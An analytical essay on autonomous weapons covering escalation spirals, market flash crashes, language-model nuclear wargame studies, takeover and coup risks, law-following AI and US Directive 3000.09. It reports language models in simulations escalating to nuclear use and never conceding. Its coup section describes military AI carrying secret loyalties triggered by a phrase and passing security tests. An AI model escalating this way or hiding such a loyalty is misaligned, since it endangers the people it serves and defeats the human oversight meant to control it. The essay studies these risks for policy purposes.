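Suppose two countries, Red and Blue, patrol a disputed strait with armed robot boats. Red's boats approach any unknown craft to identify it, and fire at anything that locks a weapons radar on to them. Blue's boats never approach, but they lock on to any unknown craft that comes within two kilometres. Two boats from the same side can meet safely, because Red boats don't lock on to each other and Blue boats don't approach each other. But when a Red boat meets a Blue one and both behave exactly as their designers intended, the Red boat approaches, the Blue boat locks on, and the Red boat opens fire.

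Crewed boats can get into the same trouble, but their captains have time to radio each other or turn away. Robot boats could lock on and fire the first shot before anyone ashore had looked at a screen. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses some analysts' fear of such "flash wars".

### How each response feeds the next

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that a textbook about flies was listed on Amazon for more than $23 million. Two sellers were setting their prices by formula. One undercut its rival slightly by charging 0.9983 times the rival's price. The other charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price, perhaps because it had no copy and would have to buy one from the first seller. Together the formulas raised the price by about 27 percent a day. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million in 52 days.

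Shots can multiply in the same way. If Red fires a shots for each shot it receives, and Blue fires b, then:

Blue's shots in round n, after one opening shot = (a × b)^n

Suppose a is 1.5, b is 0.8 and a round takes four seconds. Each round is 1.2 times as large as the last, so Blue is firing 15 shots a round after one minute and 237 after two, if its ammunition lasts. If a were 1.2 instead, a × b would be 0.96 and the exchange would die out. Blue can measure b in its own exercises, where two Blue forces would soon stop shooting at each other, but it can't measure a. Blue could set b very low to be safe, but it would then risk losing to an enemy who really is attacking.

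### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Stock markets have already had accidents of this type. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 percent, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a fund company had started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. It was set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

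In 14 seconds, from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and then rose. (The regulators' account is disputed, and prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, whose fake sell orders had added to the pressure that day.)

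Knight Capital's accident began inside a single firm. Its technicians installed new trading software on seven of eight servers but missed the last one, which still contained an old routine. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, that routine kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The firm lost over $460 million in 45 minutes.

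The SEC found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers send wrong orders too. A military crew with a few minutes to diagnose a runaway swarm could easily make a similar mistake, and an enemy would also be trying to exploit the fault.

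### Why war has no circuit breaker

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent they close for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply late in the afternoon. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10 percent fall in the Dow, and the drop during that year's flash crash was slightly smaller.

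Individual shares have limits too. During most of the day, the price of a large company's share may not move more than 5 percent from its average over the previous five minutes. If trading stays stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses it for five minutes. These limits and pauses give people time to find out what is happening, but they don't repair a faulty program.

Exchanges can do this because every trade passes through them and they have the authority to stop everyone at once. A trader loses little by pausing when competitors must pause as well. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, as they did in 2010 when they cancelled trades at prices at least 60 percent away from earlier ones. In war, nobody sees every shot or has authority over both sides, and deaths can't be undone. A side that pauses alone may also lose its force.

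A force can still set its own circuit breaker. Blue could require a commander's approval for further fire once its ships have fired ten shots between them in a minute. The exchange grows only if both sides keep returning fire, so Blue's limit would stop the growth even if Red had no limit. But an enemy who knew the limit could use decoys to draw ten shots and then attack. Blue might therefore exempt missile defence, where waiting for approval could mean losing a ship.

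### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research institute, used a wargame to study this problem for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Human players fought a conventional conflict with crewed and autonomous forces, and could choose how much autonomy their systems had. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation.

Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve. Giving machines more freedom to fire can make a threat more convincing, because the commander is less able to back down. It is also dangerous in a crisis, because it removes a check on escalation. An opponent may not notice the signal, because a change in software settings is invisible from outside.

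RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting human signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. A patrol boat's crew may turn away to offer the other side a way out, but software built to recognise threats might register only a change of course. RAND's study was exploratory, so it is evidence that unintended escalation can happen, but not of how often it would happen.

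### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can now run such games with language models as the players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers across 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

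The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that side knew the change was accidental, so the other had to guess whether the attack was deliberate.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of those cases an accident raised an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum.

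The results also show why testing a system against copies of itself can mislead. In a scenario about a threatened alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Each result comes from a single game, so chance may explain some of the difference.

GPT-5.2 also escalated more in games with deadlines, crossing the tactical nuclear threshold in all of them, compared with 17 percent of its open-ended games. Payne notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate. Even so, a tester who saw only the open-ended games would have thought GPT-5.2 far more restrained than it was.

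Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times by choosing from a short list of actions. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

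The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked such a model the same question twice could therefore get different advice. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

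### What simulated players can and cannot show

It is still unclear why models escalate. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points to the training data. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they voice their doubts in private.

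League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the rules of simulated conflicts lead AI models to escalate. In their own simulation, models playing two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

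League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and admit they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose running one model a few hundred times to find out. That would be well worth doing, because a commander can change a machine's objective much more easily than its training.

Other features of a game can also affect its results. Every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, whereas RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations that mostly ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Running a game more times doesn't remove a bias that every copy of a model shares. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier, apparently because the model was repeating history.

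These experiments are therefore useful for studying how particular models behave and for comparing many pairs of opponents cheaply. They are poor evidence about human leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The experiments are also poor evidence about drones, whose targeting software works very differently. They are more relevant to programs that advise commanders.

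### Do fewer soldiers at risk mean more wars?

Even autonomous weapons that never fire by mistake could make war more likely by making it politically easier to start. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that political backlash over soldiers' deaths restrains governments. If machines do the fighting, a strong country can attack a weak one with less opposition at home. Two strong countries may also be more willing to start small clashes, any of which could escalate.

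Better technology doesn't solve this problem, because more capable machines replace more soldiers, and total deaths can still rise if governments intervene often enough. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that a weak country that can't kill an attacker's soldiers may turn to terrorism against the attacker's civilians. They recommend keeping a substantial number of people on the battlefield, but few governments would agree to endanger their own soldiers to restrain their own decisions.

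A good counterargument is that losing a machine leaves more room for restraint than losing a person. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million. President Trump prepared an air strike in response, then called it off, saying that killing 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. That December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States responded with air strikes, and a week after the attack it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

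Those two crises differed in other ways, but experiments support the same idea. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames with American national security professionals and found that they were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but retaliated less when they lost a drone. Both sides of the argument may therefore be right. Uncrewed forces could cause more incidents, with each less likely to become a war. The overall risk depends on which effect is larger.

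The argument that losing uncrewed machines is unlikely to cause escalation is weaker for armed autonomous systems than for surveillance drones. A government may tolerate the loss of its own robot boat, but not the deaths of sailors killed by the other side's boat.

### The cost of falling behind

Governments also worry that rivals will overtake them if they are too careful. Bondar and Mande of CSIS write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is using autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. They expect that the first country to build software that can direct a whole autonomous force will gain an advantage similar to the one the first nuclear weapons gave.

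The point about learning is convincing, since a force that never tries a weapon won't discover its faults. The nuclear comparison is less convincing. The Soviet Union tested its bomb only four years after the United States, and drone advantages can disappear much faster, as the FP-1's falling success rate shows.

An unreliable weapon also gives little advantage. When Patriot crews put their batteries on standby after the loss of the Tornado, the coalition also lost some of its air defence. If a country fields an unreliable swarm before its enemies field theirs, the main result may be that they learn how to defeat it.

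Bondar and Mande's recommendations are fairly cautious. They want the United States to experiment now in its own exercises and to study how its systems fail as it gives them more autonomy. That is compatible with strict limits on use in combat. The argument becomes dangerous when each side skips tests because it assumes the other is skipping them.

### Measures between rivals

Rivals can reduce that suspicion without giving up any weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) distinguishes arms control, which limits weapons, from confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation.

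Limits on autonomy would be hard to verify. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show what a drone's software will do, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors left.

Rules about visible behaviour are easier to check. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. A similar rule against locking on in peacetime would have prevented the fight between the Red and Blue boats. Both governments would have to build the rule into their software, but each could see whether the other's boats obeyed it.

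States could also mark autonomous craft with a special light or radio signal, or announce their patrols in advance. Blue's crews would then know that an approaching boat was following a program and might not be a deliberate threat. Marking works better in a tense peace than in war, when an enemy could copy the signal or use it to find boats that are easy to trick.

Opposing states could keep their autonomous forces apart by agreeing on separate zones. Red and Blue might each keep armed autonomous boats at least ten kilometres from the middle of the strait and patrol the gap with crewed ships. Satellites and radar could detect a boat in the gap but could not always show whether it had a crew. The country with the stronger claim to those waters might refuse the arrangement, and an autonomous boat that received a false satellite position could enter the gap by mistake.

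An incident channel lets one government tell another that an attack was an accident. In Payne's games, 86 percent of matches had at least one accident, and the opponent couldn't reliably recognise it as one. A call can't stop an exchange that lasts seconds, but it might prevent the larger retaliation that leaders consider an hour later. The other side still has to believe the caller, so it would help if the machines kept records both governments could examine.

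The most widely accepted measure is to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that they will do this. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over such decisions, according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. The promise does not limit how much a leader may rely on AI for warnings and advice, or set a minimum time for the leader to decide.

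### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House in September 2026 and agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

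In the same interview Bessent described a much narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part in every drone attack, while under the narrower one a general could order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets for a week.

Bessent's remarks leave unclear which version the leaders agreed to, and neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders also differ on how far to restrict AI in general. In September Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). In November Trump rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects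 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments included it in their official accounts of the meeting, whereas Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in an interview. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could set out the Shenzhen agreement's terms. Those terms would affect the boats in the strait only if they covered single engagements as well as "major" operations, and specified whether a person must approve each shot or only the patrol.

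## Protection against takeover and misuse by those in command

A rule that a person must approve every shot gives little protection if the wrong person is approving. A force can work as its designers intended and still serve an enemy who has broken into it, a technician or supplier who abuses legitimate access, or a lawful commander who gives unlawful orders. Better passwords can keep out an enemy hacker, but they do much less against a technician who already has one and nothing against a president who is entitled to give orders.

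### One program, thousands of weapons

If one program directs a thousand robot tanks, a plotter who controls that program can turn them all against their own government without having to persuade or deceive the thousand crews that manned tanks would need.

A single breach can disable many devices at once, as an attack on the American satellite company Viasat showed. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers got into the network that managed customers' modems. According to Viasat, they then sent legitimate management commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory, and tens of thousands of modems across Europe went offline. The modems accepted the commands because they came through the proper channel.

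A takeover, like a common-mode failure, can affect every identical machine at once, but the attacker also chooses the moment and the targets. In the 200-drone model, a shared flaw caused up to 800 attacks on whatever the drones mistook for targets. A hacker with the same 800 missiles could aim them all at government buildings or at the force's own airfields. Fuel and ammunition would still limit the attack, but the hacker could potentially remove limits that exist only in software.

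The coordinating software that CSIS recommends for the American military would increase the damage a takeover could do. It would handle millions of data feeds at once and let an Army drone direct a Navy munition that was closer to the target. At present, each manufacturer supplies control software for its own drones, and the services are building rival networks. This is inefficient, as CSIS argues, but it also means that someone who breaks into one company's software gains control of only that company's drones.

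### Defences against intruders and insiders

A digital signature lets a drone check who sent an order. The commander's device uses a secret key to compute a number from the order, and the drone checks that number against the order with the matching public key. If anyone changes a single digit of the target's coordinates, the check fails. The order also needs a serial number and an expiry time. Otherwise an enemy could record Monday's valid order to attack a bridge and send it again on Friday, when friendly troops are crossing.

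Signatures don't help if someone steals the key or corrupts the software before its maker signs it. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from the American software company SolarWinds. The updates carried the company's valid signature, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. An army could test each update itself and install it on a tenth of its drones first, but hidden code might stay inactive until the whole fleet had it.

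Putting weapon controls on a separate network keeps a hacker who gets into an office computer from reaching the missiles directly. But target data and software updates still have to move between the networks, and a hacker could use any of these transfers to get in.

A force can also limit what one account may order. If 20 accounts each control 50 of its 1,000 drones, a stolen password exposes only 50. The drones themselves have to enforce this limit, because an intruder who controlled the central program could delete a limit stored there.

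Requiring several people to approve an order makes abuse harder but may delay a legitimate order. Suppose five officers hold keys, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of being willing to join a plot and a 20 percent chance of being unreachable when a legitimate order is urgent.

| Approvals needed | Chance that plotters hold enough keys | Chance that enough officers are reachable |
|---|---|---|
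| 1 of 5 | 41 percent | More than 99.9 percent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9 percent | 94 percent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 percent | 33 percent |

Requiring approval from three of five officers looks like a good compromise, but only if the officers are independent. A general who appoints all five can pick people who will go along with a plot, so at least one of the five should come from outside the chain of command. No army could collect three approvals before every shot, but it could require them for rare orders with wide effects, such as adding a new type of target, updating the whole fleet's software or using armed drones at home.

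A drone out of radio contact can't receive a warning that someone has stolen a key. Permissions that expire after an hour would limit the damage, but jamming that lasted more than an hour would then force drones to abandon their attacks.

Good records make it harder to hide who ordered an attack, though they won't stop it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old order, the code in the next entry no longer matches it. A person who controlled the entire log could recalculate every code, so a court or legislature should regularly receive a copy of the latest code.

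### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied countries' aircraft. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. The lock is part of the weapon, so a thief would still need the code. Designers could put a similar lock between a drone's computer and its warhead.

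Crews may weaken a weapon's lock if it could slow them down. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the US Air Force kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years. The Air Force denied it. Drone crews would be tempted more often, because nuclear weapons stay locked for decades while an army at war may unlock thousands of drones a day. Enemies also regularly capture drones and can search them for keys, so each drone needs its own key.

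A lock on the warhead does not control what a drone attacks once it is unlocked. More importantly, nuclear locks enforce the president's authority without limiting it. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the officers who receive the order check whether it is genuine, not whether it is wise. The locks are therefore a useful model for keeping out intruders, but they do not prevent misuse by a lawful commander.

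### Coups without soldiers

The traditional protection against a commander's unlawful orders is that soldiers may refuse them. In August 1991 members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the protection that comes from leaders needing other people's support to seize power. A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal to one person, and would then need hardly any human supporters. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military robots that pass their security tests and carry out a coup after the army deploys them. A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

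O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, make a similar argument about government as a whole. An aspiring dictator needs the cooperation of the army, the police, the civil service and workers in the wider economy, any of whom could refuse. They call this dependence on a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" a significant safeguard against tyranny. Officials may also disobey unlawful orders because they fear prison, a threat that does not deter machines.

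Autonomy would gradually weaken the check that comes from needing many people's cooperation. Flying 1,000 of today's FPV drones at once takes 3,000 to 6,000 people, any of whom could refuse or warn others. If one person could direct 100 drones, ten could command all 1,000. Plotters whose drones need a fresh battery every 20 minutes would still need people to charge, arm and launch them, although those people might not know what the mission was for.

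Human refusal is also an unreliable protection. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the troops went in. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers. The Army concealed the massacre for more than a year, and courts-martial convicted only one officer. A signed log of every order and shot would have made the massacre much harder to hide.

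This is a good argument for keeping records, but it is stronger for war crimes than for coups. Records deter people who expect to face an independent court, and someone who has just seized power may control the courts. Refusal can stop a coup while it is happening, though it often fails.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If four suppliers each provided the software for a quarter of an army's drones, a secret loyalty in one product would compromise only a quarter of them. Using several suppliers wouldn't protect against misuse by a president who lawfully commands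 all the drones.

Secret loyalties are also hard to find by testing. A robot might behave perfectly until it receives one particular phrase, and a million random trials would almost certainly not include it. As well as testing the robot, inspectors would have to examine how the developer trained the software and who could change it.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose restoring the possibility of refusal by building machines that can refuse orders. A law-following AI would serve its commander but refuse orders that break important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Older proposals would have required programmers to translate each law into code. Current AI models can read laws in ordinary language, so they could in principle apply a much wider range of laws.

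Governments would test each system before deployment and bar it from sensitive roles if it scored too low. They could also buy computer chips that run only certified systems. O'Keefe and colleagues favour checks before deployment because legal immunities often make it hard to sue governments and their officials afterwards.

If machines are to refuse illegal orders, someone has to decide what the law means. A machine that relied on its own reading might reach eccentric conclusions. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many questions about presidential power never reach a court. American presidents can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If the machines had to accept these interpretations, a president could get an illegal order carried out by issuing a memo that declared it legal, but if they didn't, software could overrule an elected president on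 a disputed point of law.

Relying on judges concentrates power in a different way, since a single judge's ruling might change how every machine behaves at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. That would take days at best, and a coup may be over by then.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) suggests that military AI could stay out of a constitutional crisis in which the law really is unclear, and leave the matter to human troops. This seems the best default at home, where a pause is less dangerous than in battle. But plotters with enough loyal soldiers could create a legal dispute to keep the machines from defending the government.

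### Judging the law in time

The laws of war are often vague on purpose, because their drafters couldn't foresee every situation. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) gives the example of wounded soldiers, whom the law protects only if they have stopped fighting. The test is whether a reasonable fighter in the same circumstances would think they had. The rule against excessive civilian harm requires weighing that harm against the expected military advantage, but there is no agreed formula for doing so (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

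No lawyer can advise a machine that has lost contact. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the machine may also be operating alongside allied forces. Those allies may have signed different treaties, so an order that is lawful for one country's drones may be unlawful for another's.

Law-following suits orders better than individual shots because there is more time to assess an order. A machine could spend several minutes before launch considering an order to patrol a city and fire on protesters, but it can't take that long to decide whether a soldier is surrendering. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* discusses whether robots should refuse orders that appear "manifestly unlawful". Limiting refusal to these cases would make mistakes rarer, though a careful plotter would avoid giving obviously unlawful orders.

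*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) reports a test in which eight AI models received 322 requests to violate the laws of war. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of them, but Hernandez Delgado considers these refusals fragile. A model that refused 95 percent would still have complied about 16 times, and a commander with bad intentions needs the model to accept only one version of an order.

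A commander can also lie about the facts. A soldier in the street can see that an "armed column" is a crowd of students, but a drone that relies on the commander's map and target labels may not detect the lie. Independent sensors would help, provided the commander couldn't switch them off.

### When refusal goes wrong

In war, a wrongful refusal can kill too, for example if a drone won't attack a lawful target that is firing on friendly troops. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the software refuses every unlawful order but also 1 percent of lawful ones. It would refuse about 100 lawful orders for every unlawful one. Commanders would soon demand an override, but an override that a commander can use alone removes the protection against that commander.

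An enemy could also exploit the drones' ability to refuse orders. It might put red crosses on ammunition trucks or send a forged court ruling to make the drones hold their fire. A hacker who couldn't take control of a force might still be able to disable it this way.

One answer is to make the rules for overriding a machine's refusal depend on the mission. Against a foreign army, two officers could override a refusal within seconds, and the log would record both names. For armed operations at home, an override could require approval from outside the military. The machine would need a reliable way to determine which country it was in, and a false satellite signal could cause it to get this wrong.

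An autonomous weapon that obeyed the law perfectly would still lack a soldier's freedom to show mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow the law better than people do, but object that they would "systematically apply force to the full extent legally authorized". The freedom to hold back also matters in a coup, because a ruler who first obtained an emergency law could give orders that law-following machines would carry out but many soldiers would refuse.

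### Should the state or the supplier control the software?

CSIS argues that the military should own the software that coordinates its drones, because software this important, like the nuclear arsenal, should not belong to a private company. Companies would still write the software, but a chief executive could not decide how the force used it. It would also matter less if an ally objected to a particular company.

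*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how a supplier can influence military decisions without giving orders. The supplier can build refusals into its model, change the model's behaviour in an update, threaten to withdraw the service, or keep records that the army can't inspect. Officers may also gradually adapt their plans to what the product allows. Supplier influence became an urgent issue in 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to label the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (Human Rights Watch, *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, 2026).

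Wei and Shu would treat commercial models as replaceable parts. The models would analyse data and suggest options, while software owned by the state would handle approvals, limits and records. If a supplier withdrew its model or an update caused problems, the army could switch to another model or return to the old version. No model's output could trigger an attack without authorisation. The design is sensible but conceptual. Wei and Shu don't test whether an army could swap models in the middle of a war.

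The state also has the stronger legal claim to control. Sari and Evans point out that the law of armed conflict binds states but doesn't oblige companies to make products that comply with it. A company may therefore spend years on a system that an army can't lawfully use. The main guidance on military AI from Britain's Ministry of Defence has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. Sari and Evans want the ministry to tell companies early what the law requires.

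If suppliers kept some control over the systems they sell, they could refuse when a government goes too far. But voters can't remove a supplier's chief executive, and a supplier with that much power over its systems is also well placed to build a secret loyalty into them.

State ownership makes misuse by a supplier less likely but can make misuse by a commander easier. An army that can quickly replace a model when its supplier withdraws can also replace one that refuses unlawful orders. Buying from several suppliers doesn't prevent this, because a commander can look for the model most likely to comply.

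A better arrangement would divide control within the state. The defence ministry could own the software and change suppliers freely, while a court or legislative committee held one of the keys needed to change the rules on which orders the drones refuse. The drones would have to check for that key themselves. Otherwise, a minister could bypass it by ordering a technician to edit the central program.

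## Approval, law and responsibility

Directive 3000.09 sets out how the Pentagon decides whether the US military may build and use an autonomous weapon. When the first version appeared on 21 November 2012, no other country had made such a detailed policy public, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Its aim, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted it at the time, was "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements.

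In January 2023 the Pentagon replaced its 15-page directive on autonomy in weapon systems with a 24-page version that added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart of decisions and a working group to help officials through the process. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits, and Garamone (2023) described the core as unchanged in the department's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

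### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack, although many people believe it does, including a Pentagon official who told NOTUS so in June 2026. The directive sets up special reviews for autonomous weapons, which would be pointless if every attack needed a person's approval. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

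US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a commander can exercise all of that judgment before launch. For example, a commander who sends out a radar-hunting drone might choose the search area, the duration and the list of radar models without ever seeing the target.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Some vagueness is useful, because people can't be involved in the same way when a gun has four seconds to stop a missile as when a bomb falls on a town. But reviewers will find it hard to reject a weapon for allowing too little judgment if nobody has specified how much is enough. Allied standards are just as vague. Britain's policy refers to "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's to "appropriate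 levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

Other parts of the directive are easier to check. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, and must report the system's status. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For example, a tester could give 20 operators the Patriot battery of 2003 and count how many realise that switching it to "ready" would make it fire.

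### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Refusing a weapon at the first review saves money, and officials at the second can use test results.

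A weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially after approval.

U.S. Department of Defense policy exempts four groups of weapons from these senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and that engage only objects
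- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and that engage only objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and someone must document why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. One weakness is that the service that wants the weapon also submits it for senior review, so if the service decides that a doubtful case is exempt, senior officials may never see it.

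Commanders need new approval before using or modifying a weapon in ways that go beyond its exemption. This applies to switching a semi-autonomous drone into a fully autonomous mode, though the rule works only if commanders obey it.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons for keeping these waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. A waiver makes sense for a weapon that could protect troops already under attack, but an army at war always has urgent needs, so the exception could apply to most new weapons just when enemies are trying hardest to find their faults.

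### Three systems in the procedure

| System | Does it need the senior reviews? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's defensive gun | No | Loss of supervision, or people among its targets |
| Loitering weapon against radars | Yes, both | An operator approving each target, with no autonomous mode |
| Software that assigns targets | Only if it counts as part of a weapon | Sending attack orders without a person's approval |

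The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American and allied warships, fires thousands of rounds a minute at incoming missiles. Its automatic mode makes it an autonomous weapon, but it is exempt because it defends a crewed ship, it attacks objects and a sailor can stop it. On an uncrewed ship, the gun would still be exempt as long as an operator supervised it. The operator would need a radio link to do so, and if an enemy jammed it, the gun would no longer meet that condition.

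The exemption for such guns is reasonable, but they can still cause accidents. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing the practice target. The crew ejected and survived. An investigation found that an officer had given the order to fire too early.

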